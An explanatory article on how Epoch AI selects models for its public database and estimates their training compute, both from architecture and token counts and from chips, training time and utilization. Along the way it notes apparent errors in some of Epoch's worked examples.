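# How Epoch AI Estimates Training Compute and Builds Its Database of Notable AI Models

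## What the database records and which models it includes

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that studies what drives progress in artificial intelligence. It keeps a free public database of machine learning models, from the first neural networks of the 1950s to the systems of 2026. For each model, the database lists the developer, release date, size, and the data and chips used to train it. It also gives the model's training compute, which is the amount of arithmetic used to train it, when Epoch can find or estimate that number.

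A machine learning model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn an input into an output. A training run sets those numbers. In the forward pass, the computer runs an example from the training data, such as a passage of text, through the model to get a prediction. It then compares the prediction with the right answer and, in the backward pass, works back through the model to compute how each weight should change to reduce the error. The computer adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the cycle with the next examples until the run ends. Both passes consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions, each of which is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. (FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures the speed of a chip.) Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train the final version of a model. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*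 puts the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at roughly 10²³ FLOP.

*AI and compute* (2018), an OpenAI analysis by Amodei and Hernandez, argued that progress in AI depends on algorithms, data and compute, and that compute is by far the easiest to measure. They counted compute per model, rather than per chip or per data centre, because they thought that number was the most likely to track how powerful the best models are. Epoch AI added in *Please Report Your Compute* that consistent figures would let researchers tell how much of a gain came from scale and how much from new algorithms, and would help forecasters anticipate new capabilities. Regulators also use training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch publishes a list of models it estimates are over that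 threshold.

### Origin and growth

Amodei and Hernandez studied about 15 systems. They chose systems that had well-known results, used a lot of compute for their time, and were described in enough detail in their papers to estimate that compute. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012.

Epoch began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected such data on a larger scale, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. On 20 January 2022, Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim, Marius Hobbhahn, Tamay Besiroglu, Anson Ho and Pablo Villalobos published *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, a methods note on how to estimate compute from a model's architecture and data or from its hardware and training time. In February the same six published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, the paper for which they had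 built the dataset. It covered 123 "milestone" systems. Its main regressions used 19 systems from before 2010 and 98 from 2010 onwards, leaving out a few with unusually little compute. The paper did well, and the group founded Epoch AI to carry on the work.

The database held 796 notable models when Cottier, Rahman and colleagues used it for *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024). Only 276 of them had both a compute estimate and a publication date between October 2015 and the end of 2023, and 41 of those 276 ranked among the ten most compute-intensive models when they were released. When Epoch AI opened its data hub in June 2024, it offered two datasets, one of over 800 notable models and one of over 180 large-scale models.

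The later totals are much higher, partly because they include more than notable models. Epoch documented only its notable models until 22 July 2025, when it widened the documentation to every model it had on record, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which sets out the entry rules, puts that wider collection at 3,545 models on 13 June 2026. Epoch AI's *Records*, which describes the database field by field, gives a total of 3,731 in late November. The difference between 796 and 3,731 therefore does not measure the growth of a single list.

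The table shows the parts of the database separately. The March figures come from a download that Malik (2026), a student at the University of Calgary, profiled in *CPSC 573 Final Project*. Both columns count the records in which Epoch had filled in the relevant field.

| Part of the database | Rule | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | Meets the conditions for entry | 3,237 | 3,731 |
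| Notable models | Meets at least one notability criterion | 932 | 1,128 |
| Large-scale models | Training compute above 10²³ FLOP, or possibly so | 501 | 521 |
| Frontier models | Among the highest in training compute at release | 137 | 138 |
| Models with a training compute figure | Reported or estimated | 1,379 | 1,429 |

The large-scale threshold is fixed, so more models cross it every year. Epoch also includes models that probably exceeded it but whose developers disclosed too little for an estimate, such as Claude 3 and Sora. The frontier threshold rises as developers train models with more compute. On its database page, Epoch AI defined frontier models as the top ten by training compute in late July 2026, and as the top five by early October. Applying the narrower rule to the whole history should have cut the number of frontier models sharply, but the count rose from 137 to 138, so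 the records may still follow the top-ten rule.

Large models are not necessarily notable. Malik matched Epoch's download files by model name and found only 157 of 491 large-scale models in the notable file. Cost explains part of this. Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which Epoch estimates cost about $1.1 million. A model trained with just over 10²³ FLOP would have cost a fraction of that, too little to qualify as notable on cost alone.

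### What counts as training compute

The recorded training compute covers only the run that produced the released model. Developers usually train many smaller or failed versions first, to choose settings such as the number of layers. Epoch leaves these out because papers seldom report them, as its *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) explains. Using evidence on GPT-3, two other language models and Meta's computing infrastructure, Cottier and colleagues estimated that a model's whole development, including experiments and failed attempts, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run alone.

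Epoch's compute figure for the final model includes pretraining, the long first phase on general data. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, it also includes the training of any existing model that the developers built in as a component. For example, if a system joins a new image module to an already trained language model, its total includes the language model's compute. The training time column, however, excludes time spent on a previously published base model. The compute and time listed for a model can therefore cover different amounts of training, and dividing one by the other can give a meaningless result.

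Epoch's documents are inconsistent about where fine-tuning compute is recorded. Fine-tuning is further training, usually much shorter, that adapts a finished model to a purpose such as conversation. *Estimation* puts this compute in a separate column, and counts as fine-tuning whatever the developers call fine-tuning or any distinct phase that clearly starts from a pretrained model. But *Records* defines the main training compute field as "pretrain + finetune", as does Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* from early 2024. In a copy of Epoch's files on DataHub, a column in the frontier file gives total compute as "base + finetune", which suggests that Epoch means the total to include both, at least there. Adding the main and fine-tuning columns may therefore count fine-tuning twice, and using only the main column may miss it.

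Only 260 of the 3,731 records have a fine-tuning figure, so the question does not come up for most rows, but an empty cell does not mean that the developer did no fine-tuning. Malik also found that the column for post-training compute, which covers everything after pretraining, has only one entry. The safest course is to read a record's notes, where Epoch's staff write down what they added up.

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running sum. Chips can do this in one instruction, called a fused multiply-add, which Epoch counts as two FLOP. The 2022 methods note uses this convention because chip makers do the same when they state a chip's peak speed. Some papers and software tools count a multiply-add as one FLOP, so a figure copied from them without correction is half what it should be. Another common unit, the petaflop/s-day used by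 Amodei and Hernandez, is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 10²⁰ FLOP.

Epoch counts an operation as one FLOP whether it uses 32-bit numbers or less precise 16-bit ones, although chips do 16-bit arithmetic much faster. Two models with equal totals may therefore have needed quite different amounts of chip time. For some older models, which worked with whole numbers, Epoch records integer operations in the same column.

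### Which models get in

To enter Epoch's database, a model must have reliable documentation showing that it existed and mattered to machine learning, contain a component that learns, and have been trained. When developers release a model in several sizes, Epoch prefers the version that used the most compute and adds others only if they are notable in their own right.

Notability is a separate label, and a model needs only one ground for it. The grounds have changed since 2022.

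| Ground | 2022 paper | Guide of early 2024 | Rules in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 | Over 5,000 |
| Training cost | None | None | Over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the costliest model to date if that is more |
| Use | Deployment in a notable context | Significant use | Over one million monthly active users |
| State of the art | Important advance | Improvement on a recognised benchmark | Best existing model for a task of genuine interest |
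| History | Historical importance | Historical relevance | Significance equivalent to the other grounds |
| Staff judgement | For models from 2020 onwards | Not listed | For any model at least as notable as the rest |

The second half of the cost rule, the 1% threshold, now sets the minimum. The largest cost in Malik's download was about $388 million, and 1% of that is $3.9 million. In 2023, Cottier and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4, then the most expensive model, at $40 million. One percent of that was only $400,000, so the $1 million floor applied, and Llama 2-70B narrowly exceeded it. Epoch has cost estimates for just 225 models, so it can't apply the rule to most of the database.

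The usual evidence that a model is state of the art is the best score on a recognised benchmark, a standard test that researchers use to compare models. Epoch recognises a benchmark if it has at least 100 citations, has at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or is a key result of a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Staff may also accept other evidence, such as a good study of user preferences. They accepted GraphCast, a weather model, because its developers had compared it with other forecasting models on a weather database, although that database is not a benchmark.

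Models that set no records can qualify through historical significance. Many early neural networks performed worse than rival techniques but still influenced later work. Epoch looks for evidence of this influence in textbooks, reviews and the citations of later notable models. The last criterion is open-ended. Epoch's example is a model with the best performance for its cost on an important task, but not the top score.

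Epoch illustrates the rules with examples. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, the paper on DeepMind's game-playing network DQN, clearly qualifies because it is well documented, has over 5,000 citations and advanced the state of the art in autonomous gameplay. Amodei and Hernandez estimate that DQN took about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to train, some forty million times less than the large-scale threshold. Epoch also includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, a learning machine that Marvin Minsky built in 1951. It has no paper of its own, but other sources confirm that it existed, and it was one of the first neural learning systems. Epoch excludes Minsky's later *Theory of neural-analog reinforcement systems and its application to the brain model problem*, which is historically significant but entirely theoretical, with no trained model.

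The fourth case, *Scaling scaling laws with board games*, did train small models, to study how performance changes with scale. Epoch rejects it because it has few citations, used little compute and did not attempt a record. These are criteria for notability, so under the present rules failing them should keep a model out of the notable subset but not out of the database. The example makes more sense for the years when Epoch documented only notable models.

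Epoch AI's pages give different criteria for notable models, so it is easy to quote the wrong rule. On 23 November 2026, the main database page still listed over 1,000 citations as one way for a model to qualify as notable. That definition didn't mention cost, but a list further down the page included a development cost of over one million dollars. The changelog doesn't record the move to 5,000 citations. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes the figures, gives the cost rule as one million dollars without the 1% clause.

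### What the selection does to a trend

The full database is not a representative sample of machine learning, and Epoch does not claim that it is. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), it includes notable and large models, plus any that staff came across in other projects, such as studies of algorithmic progress and AI for biology. In Malik's download, biology was the second-largest field after language, with 375 models compared with 270 for vision. A chart of all models by field would therefore partly reflect Epoch's research agenda. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018, and the database had 1,801 and 536 of these, respectively, in June 2026. Epoch expects to have missed more models in specialised fields such as audio generation.

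The notable subset follows a clearer rule, but choosing its models also takes judgement. Sevilla and colleagues warned that subjective selection favours large, recent models, and that a higher share of these lengthens the estimated doubling time, making growth look slower. In their data, the large-scale models that began to appear in late 2015 used far more compute than the rest, but their compute grew more slowly. For 2016 to 2022, they found doubling times of 10.7 months for large-scale models, 5.9 months for the others and 6.7 months for all models together. The uncertainty ranges for the last two overlap heavily, so including the large-scale models had a modest effect on the estimate.

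The newer cost criterion probably has the opposite effect, making a fitted trend steeper. Few early models can have met it. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez thought that the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, and that each run used up only a small part of that value. The criterion therefore adds almost only recent models, and selecting them for high cost is nearly the same as selecting them for high compute. Malik found a correlation of 0.93 between cost and compute on logarithmic scales. Selection also affects counts of notable models. In a forecast that Longterm Wiki reproduces, Epoch cautioned that its projected numbers of models above a given compute threshold would fall short of the true totals as the threshold fell behind the frontier, because models with less compute are less likely to qualify as notable or to have public documentation.

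The choice of years can affect an estimated doubling time more than the choice of models. Epoch estimated that training compute doubled about every six months, and presented this as a correction of OpenAI's estimate of 3.4 months, based on roughly ten times as much data. But when Sevilla and colleagues restricted their dataset to almost the same period as OpenAI's, September 2012 to December 2017, they got 3.7 months, so the extra models hardly changed the result. The difference came from including later years, when growth was slower, or, on the interpretation they preferred, from separating large-scale models from the rest.

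In June 2026 Epoch had only 215 models from the six decades before 2010, compared with 3,306 from the years since. It had found the older ones mainly in textbooks and reviews, which cover the work that later researchers thought important. With only 19 systems from before 2010, Sevilla and colleagues estimated that training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months in that period, a much wider range than their 5.0 to 6.2 months for 2010 to 2022. They also expected that a broader search would find more low-compute experiments from the later part of the early period than from its beginning, because fewer records survive from earlier years, and that including them would make early growth look slightly slower.

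Recent models are added with a delay. Epoch runs an automated search every week, and staff add models by hand. The most prominent releases should appear within days according to *Inclusion*, or within two weeks according to the main database page. Lesser ones can take months. Malik's March 2026 download contained 946 models from 2024 and only 538 from 2025, but that isn't enough to conclude that developers released fewer. The best-known models are added first and tend to use more training compute, so the most recent part of a compute chart probably sits too high at first and comes down as smaller models are added.

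## Counting operations from the architecture and data

If a developer publishes a model's design and the amount of data used to train it, anyone can estimate the training compute by multiplying the number of arithmetic operations needed for one example by the number of examples. Epoch AI prefers this method, called operation counting, when it has the inputs. The main alternative requires the type and number of chips, the training time, and the utilization, which is the share of the chips' peak speed achieved during training. Developers seldom report utilization, and Epoch AI has a model utilization figure for only 63 of its 3,731 records. Operation counting also works for older papers that do not describe the hardware.

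### From one connection to a whole run

A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which holds a number. In a fully connected layer, each unit multiplies the number from every unit in the previous layer by the weight of the connection between them, then adds up the results. Each connection therefore requires one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. A layer that connects 1,000 units to 500 others has 500,000 connections and requires about a million FLOP. The layer also adds a constant to each output and applies a simple function, but Epoch ignores these steps because they take only about 1,000 FLOP.

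The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because the computer makes two calculations for each layer. It works out how the error depends on the layer's weights, which it needs in order to adjust them, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which it needs in order to continue to the layer before. Each calculation is about as large as the layer's forward pass. That makes 4 FLOP per connection on the way back and 6 in all, or three times the forward pass alone:

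Training compute ≈ 2 × connections × 3 × examples × epochs

An epoch is one complete pass through the training data. Some papers give the number of training steps instead. In that case, the number of steps multiplied by the batch size replaces the last two terms of the formula. The batch size is the number of examples the model processes before each adjustment of the weights.

Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla worked out for Epoch AI when the 2:1 ratio does not hold. The first layer has no layer before it, so it needs only one of the two backward calculations and its ratio is 1:1. Adjusting the weights adds 2 FLOP per weight under the simplest rule, or about 18 under a more elaborate rule called Adam. This happens only once per batch, so it adds negligible compute when batches are large. With very small batches and the simplest rule, it can raise the ratio to 3:1. Modern networks have many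 layers and train on large batches, so their ratio is close to 2:1.

Hobbhahn tested this with a profiler, a program that records the operations a computer performs. As the batches grew, a network with nearly all its weights in the first layer approached a ratio of 1:1, and one with nearly all its weights in later layers approached 2:1. But profilers are unreliable on the backward pass, as he found in related work for Epoch AI, and he had to remove operations he believed the software had counted twice. The derivation is therefore better evidence for the ratio than the measurements.

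Two appendices to Epoch AI's 2022 methods note use an older ratio of 2.5:1 for backward-pass to forward-pass compute. The one on recurrent networks therefore multiplies forward-pass compute by 3.5 instead of 3, which makes its estimate of training compute 17% higher.

### Six FLOP per parameter per token

Language models process text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. Nearly every parameter is the weight of one connection, so it accounts for 2 FLOP in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. The formula then becomes:

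Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token counts each time the model trains on it. The online textbook chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* also uses 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Llama 2-70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, each seen once, so the formula gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The notes in Epoch's record also give an estimate from chip-hours, which is 8% lower.

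The shortcut leaves out part of the arithmetic in attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token to others in the same text. Comparing tokens takes arithmetic that does not correspond to any parameter. The amount per token grows with the length of the text, so the omission hardly matters for training on short passages. Epoch AI estimates that for Llama 3 70B, the omitted arithmetic equals the parameter arithmetic only at around 50,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3, which uses an unusual form of attention, reaches that point at around 5,000 tokens when it generates text.

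### Where parameters and connections part ways

For other kinds of layer, the number of parameters can be a poor guide to the number of operations. The table gives approximate counts for the common ones, following the methods note.

| Layer | Parameters | FLOP in the forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected: N inputs, M outputs | N·M | 2·N·M |
| Convolution: D filters of size K×K×C, moved S pixels at a time over an H×W image with C channels | D·K²·C | 2·K²·C·H·W·D/S² |
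| LSTM (a recurrent layer): N inputs, M outputs | 4·(N+M)·M | 8·(N+M)·M per item in the sequence |
| Word embedding: V tokens, W numbers for each | V·W | 0 |
| Attention: A heads, input width W, key width D, head output width N, final width M, text length L | A·(W·(2D+N) + N·M) | 2·A·(W·(2D+N) + L·(D+N) + N·M) per token |

A convolution applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Each of the filter's weights therefore takes part in many connections, so doubling the number of parameters gives far too low an operation count. With word embeddings, the same calculation gives too high a count. An embedding is a table that stores a list of numbers for each token, and the computer only looks up the right row. A model with a large vocabulary can therefore have many embedding parameters that add almost nothing to its training compute.

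Mixture-of-experts models also do less arithmetic than their size suggests. They contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and send each token through only a few, so Epoch counts only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct count is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly place the model above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

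### The Transformer example

Epoch illustrates the method with the original Transformer, a translation model whose design most language models now follow. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the model, which has six encoder layers to read the source sentence and six decoder layers to write the translation. Each pair of encoder and decoder layers contains three attention sublayers and two fully connected blocks. The larger version of the model represents each token as 1,024 numbers.

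The worked example mistakenly sets the input width of the attention sublayers at 64, which is the width of each head's output. An attention sublayer has 16 heads that work in parallel, and each head takes all 1,024 numbers as input and reduces them to 64. The table repeats the calculation with an input width of 1,024 and keeps Epoch's other assumptions, an average sentence of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000.

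| Step | FLOP in Epoch's example | FLOP with input width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| One attention sublayer, per token | 2.6 × 10⁶ | 8.5 × 10⁶ |
| One fully connected block, per token | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁷ |
| All six encoder and decoder layers, per token | 2.5 × 10⁸ | 3.5 × 10⁸ |
| Final layer, per token | 6.1 × 10⁷ | 6.1 × 10⁷ |
| Whole forward pass, per token | 3.1 × 10⁸ | 4.2 × 10⁸ |
| Training run | 6.97 × 10¹⁸ | 9.3 × 10¹⁸ |

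The last row multiplies the forward pass by 3 and by 7.5 billion tokens, which is 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each. Each batch held about 25,000 source tokens and 25,000 target tokens. The calculation counts each source-target pair as one token because the source token goes through the encoder and the target token through the decoder, which together make about one pass through the whole model. Counting 50,000 tokens per batch would roughly double the result.

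The shortcut confirms the correction. Vaswani and colleagues reported 213 million parameters, and 6 × 213 million × 7.5 billion is 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They also gave the vocabulary as about 37,000 tokens, and using that instead of 30,000 raises the detailed count from 9.3 × 10¹⁸ to 9.7 × 10¹⁸. (Their own figure for training compute, 2.3 × 10¹⁹, came from the hardware and the training time.)

In a similar check, Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses the width of 64 to count the model's parameters and gets 210 million. This is close to the published number only because two errors nearly cancel, so the match is not evidence for that width. The narrow input leaves out about 53 million attention parameters. Counting two embedding tables and a final layer separately adds about 61 million parameters that do not exist, because Vaswani and colleagues used one shared matrix for all three.

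The sharing also explains why the shortcut works so well for this model. The matrix requires no FLOP when used as an embedding, but it requires the usual 2 FLOP per parameter in the forward pass when used as the final layer.

### The image-sequence example

The methods note's other worked example has a much larger error. It describes an invented network that takes sequences of 20 images, each 400 by 400 pixels with five channels. A convolution applies 16 filters, each 5 by 5 pixels, to every image in steps of two pixels. An LSTM, a layer that carries information from one image to the next, reduces the result to 256 numbers, and a small fully connected layer turns these into ten outputs.

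The formula in the layer table gives 2 × 5² × 5 × 400 × 400 × 16 / 2², or 1.6 × 10⁸ FLOP per image, for the convolution. The layer has only 2,000 weights, but it applies each one at 40,000 positions. The example uses H²·W² where the table has K²·H·W, so its result of 1.024 × 10¹² FLOP is 6,400 times too high.

The mistake also changes which layer matters. In the example, the convolution is so expensive that the LSTM drops out of the total. In fact, the LSTM takes 8 × (640,000 + 256) × 256, or about 1.3 × 10⁹ FLOP per image, eight times as much as the convolution. The two together take 1.47 × 10⁹. Training runs for ten epochs of 100 batches, with 128 sequences in each batch:

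1.47 × 10⁹ × 20 images × 3 × 128,000 sequences ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

Epoch's printed answer is 7.9 × 10¹⁸, about 700 times as much.

The wrong formula later appeared in the documentation. On 30 May 2026, the layer table in Epoch AI's *Estimation* still gave 2·H²·W²·C·D/S² for convolutions, which omits the filter size, and the Transformer example still used a width of 64. Epoch AI's changelog, last updated in July 2025, listed no correction to either. The table's row for transposed convolutions, which enlarge an image, also appears to be wrong, because it contains C² where counting the connections gives C.

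The convolution error varies by layer. For a 3 by 3 filter, it is a factor of about 5,600 on a 224 by 224 pixel image but only about 5 on a 7 by 7 one. It is unclear whether any record in the database relies on the faulty formula. When a paper states the FLOP for a forward pass, Epoch uses that number directly. For an image model without such a number, the calculation in the record's notes is worth redoing.

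### Reinforcement learning

Developers now usually follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training material. The model writes several answers to each question, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing an answer requires only forward passes, which take about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Learning from it adds a backward pass, which takes about 4 more. An answer that the developer discards therefore uses about a third as much compute as one that the model learns from, so estimating the total requires both the number of tokens generated and the number trained on.

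Developers rarely publish all the numbers needed for this count. In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated the operations used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's paper showed about 8,000 training steps and answers averaging about 4,000 tokens. It did not give the number of questions per step or answers per question, so Epoch assumed 1,024 and 64 respectively, based on DeepSeek's earlier work. Multiplying these four numbers gives about 2.1 trillion tokens. Epoch used 8 FLOP per active parameter per token instead of 6, because V3's attention roughly doubles the compute needed for generation at that length. The result was about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of the compute for pretraining.

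DeepSeek has since disclosed, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that the run took 512 H800 chips about 198 hours. An H800 peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so the chips could have performed at most 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP in 16-bit. The 8-bit peak is about twice as high, but the run would have had to sustain some 85% of it to reach Epoch's figure, which is implausible. Epoch's count was therefore almost certainly too high, probably by a factor of about ten. The most likely cause is the borrowed batch size, which Epoch had named as its largest source of uncertainty. The error has little effect on R1's total compute, most of which comes from pretraining.

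Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have no typical amount of reinforcement learning compute that Epoch could use as a default. In May 2025, Epoch AI estimated the reinforcement learning of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning at only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Microsoft had reported 90 steps, each with 64 problems and eight answers per problem, and Epoch estimated an average answer length of 10,000 tokens by eye from a chart. For Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, Epoch used chip-hours instead and got about 10²³ FLOP. Both models score well on benchmarks, so a good score doesn't indicate how much reinforcement learning a model had.

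These gaps used to matter less. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Leaving out the later stages therefore lowered the estimate by about 1%. Developers have since expanded those stages much faster than pretraining, so an estimate based only on parameters and pretraining tokens can now miss a substantial part of the training compute.

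Even a complete total doesn't show how the developer divided compute between pretraining and post-training. In a 2025 discussion written with contributors from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI explained that it adds the two together without weighting them, although a FLOP of reasoning training can improve a model far more than another FLOP of pretraining. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, while GPT-4o, its probable base model, scored 48%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, so the two models' totals would be almost the same. However, part of o1's gain came from reasoning for longer when it answers.

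The split also affects cost. Denain and Wu (2026) converted Epoch's compute figures into dollars in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, and had to treat the stages separately because chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it. They assumed a utilization of 15 to 35% for pretraining and 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, though their appendix gives 1 to 10% for reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of the first two ranges, the same number of FLOP takes about twice as much chip time in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, and with the appendix's range it takes several times as much.

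The database seldom shows how much compute each training stage used, because the main compute column in Epoch AI's *Records* combines the stages. The March 2026 files on DataHub have a separate column for post-training compute, but Malik found only one entry in it. The frontier file also has a column for compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by other models. Epoch leaves that compute out of its totals, though it can be large. For Microsoft's Phi-4, Epoch estimated it at about a quarter of the pretraining compute, but called that an extreme case.

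## Estimating from hardware and training time

When a developer publishes too little about a model for anyone to count its operations, Epoch AI can estimate the training compute from the chips. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

Training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Time is in seconds, and peak speed is the most FLOP/s one chip can perform. The formula includes utilization because no real run sustains that speed.

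### Chips and time

Multiplying the first two numbers gives chip-days, so 128 chips running for two days make 256 chip-days. Some developers report only this total, which is enough. Epoch AI's *Records* has the number of chips for 860 of its 3,731 models and the training time for 558. When a developer gives neither, Epoch's staff look for other public information or compare the model with typical training runs.

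In their cost study, Cottier and colleagues sometimes calculated chip-hours by dividing a model's training compute by the speed its chips achieved. Putting those chip-hours back into the formula returns the original compute figure, so they can't be used to check it.

Epoch knows the type of chip for 1,199 models. For the others, it may guess from the developer and the year. Google, for instance, usually trains on its own chips, called TPUs. If there was nothing to go on, Epoch AI's 2022 methods note recommended using the average peak speed of the chips in that year's papers, based on 35 publications:

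| Year | 32-bit arithmetic (10¹² FLOP/s) | 16-bit arithmetic (10¹² FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1.58 | No figure |
| 2013 | 1.58 | No figure |
| 2014 | 3.35 | No figure |
| 2015 | 4.96 | 9.43 |
| 2016 | 6.83 | No figure |
| 2017 | 5.82 | 18.7 |
| 2018 | 9.37 | 110 |
| 2019 | 67.9 | 420 |
| 2020 | 58.1 | 420 |
| 2021 | 64.7 | 366 |

The averages from 2019 onwards look too high for single chips. Nvidia's V100, a common training chip of the time, peaks at 15.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic and 125 × 10¹² in 16-bit. The table's 420 × 10¹² matches the speed of a whole board of Google's TPU v3 chips in an independent analysis, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*. Epoch probably included boards in its averages. If so, multiplying an average by the number of chips overestimates compute. For recent models, the table would underestimate compute, because it stops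 at 2021 and chips have since become several times faster.

### Number format and peak speed

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, which sets how many bits are used to store each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, while FP16 and BF16 use 16. Many chips are much faster in 16-bit formats because they have tensor cores, circuits designed to multiply large grids of numbers.

If a paper does not give the number format, Epoch assumes FP32 for models from before 2019. For later models, Epoch based its assumption in its 2022 note on who trained the model and with what software. PyTorch, a popular programming framework, began switching to 16-bit automatically on suitable chips in mid-2020. Large companies have engineers who can use the fastest format, and their runs cost enough to justify the effort. Most of the PhD students Epoch asked had not tried to optimise their training, so Epoch recommended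 assuming the framework's default for academic models.

Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) describes using a language model to search papers and code for the missing formats. This identified the format for only 272 of 837 notable models. BF16 was becoming the standard, and Epoch expected 8-bit training to take over by around 2028 if it spread at the same pace. Assuming the usual format is riskiest for the largest models, because their developers tend to adopt new formats early and many now publish few training details.

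Once the chip and format are known, the manufacturer's datasheet gives the peak speed. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* collects these figures. Some datasheets also list a higher speed for sparse networks, in which many weights are zero, but this speed does not apply to ordinary training. Versions of the same chip differ less in speed. Nvidia (2019) lists three versions of the V100, with 16-bit speeds of 112, 125 and 130 × 10¹² FLOP/s. For models trained in data centres, Epoch defaults to the version rated at 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which has faster connections between chips.

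The peak speed in the formula must also be the one the developer used to calculate utilization. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) covers training in a 4-bit format but measures utilization against the chip's BF16 peak, so utilization can exceed 100%. Multiplying that utilization by the faster 4-bit peak instead of the BF16 peak would greatly overestimate the compute.

### Image GPT and Med-BERT

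Epoch's worked example is Image GPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that generates images one pixel at a time. According to OpenAI's *Image GPT*, the version called iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train. OpenAI did not give the number format. Epoch assumed FP16, because a large company had trained a large model, and a utilization of 0.3:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

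The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Utilization | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's example | 125 × 10¹² | 0.3 | 8.1 × 10²¹ |
| Higher utilization | 125 × 10¹² | 0.5 | 1.35 × 10²² |
| Ordinary FP32 | 15.7 × 10¹² | 0.3 | 1.0 × 10²¹ |

Raising utilization from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the estimate by two-thirds. Switching to FP32 divides it by eight, so the number format affects the estimate much more in this case. The real difference between formats may be smaller, because tensor cores are hard to use fully and a 16-bit run may achieve a lower share of its peak performance. Tensor cores work best when the network's dimensions are multiples of certain numbers, which is why Epoch chose the low end of its utilization range.

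The chip-day figure is also ambiguous, because OpenAI reported results for iGPT-L at two image resolutions without specifying which one took 2,500 V100-days. Training at the higher resolution takes more compute per image, so it matters which run the figure refers to.

The same problem with number formats affects Med-BERT (Rasmy, Xiang and colleagues, *Med-BERT*, 2021), a model trained on the health records of 28 million patients to help predict disease. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the training took one V100 a week, but the developers reported neither the number format nor whether they used tensor cores. Epoch puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of four, enough to lower the record's confidence grade. The V100's ordinary FP32 and tensor-core speeds differ by a factor of eight, so the uncertainty could exceed a factor of four unless the tensor cores would have run at a lower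 utilization.

### Why utilization falls short

Chips can often do arithmetic faster than their memory can supply the numbers, so they spend part of the time waiting. Memory speeds have improved more slowly than processing speeds. A large model has to be split across many chips, which must exchange results over a network. The work rarely divides evenly, so some chips sit idle while others finish.

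*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives rough figures for some of these losses. Communication takes about 10 to 15% at 64 chips. Splitting a model's layers into four groups that work in sequence adds 15 to 25% idle time while this pipeline fills and empties. On a cluster of 512 chips, scattering a job across distant machines can make it two to three times slower.

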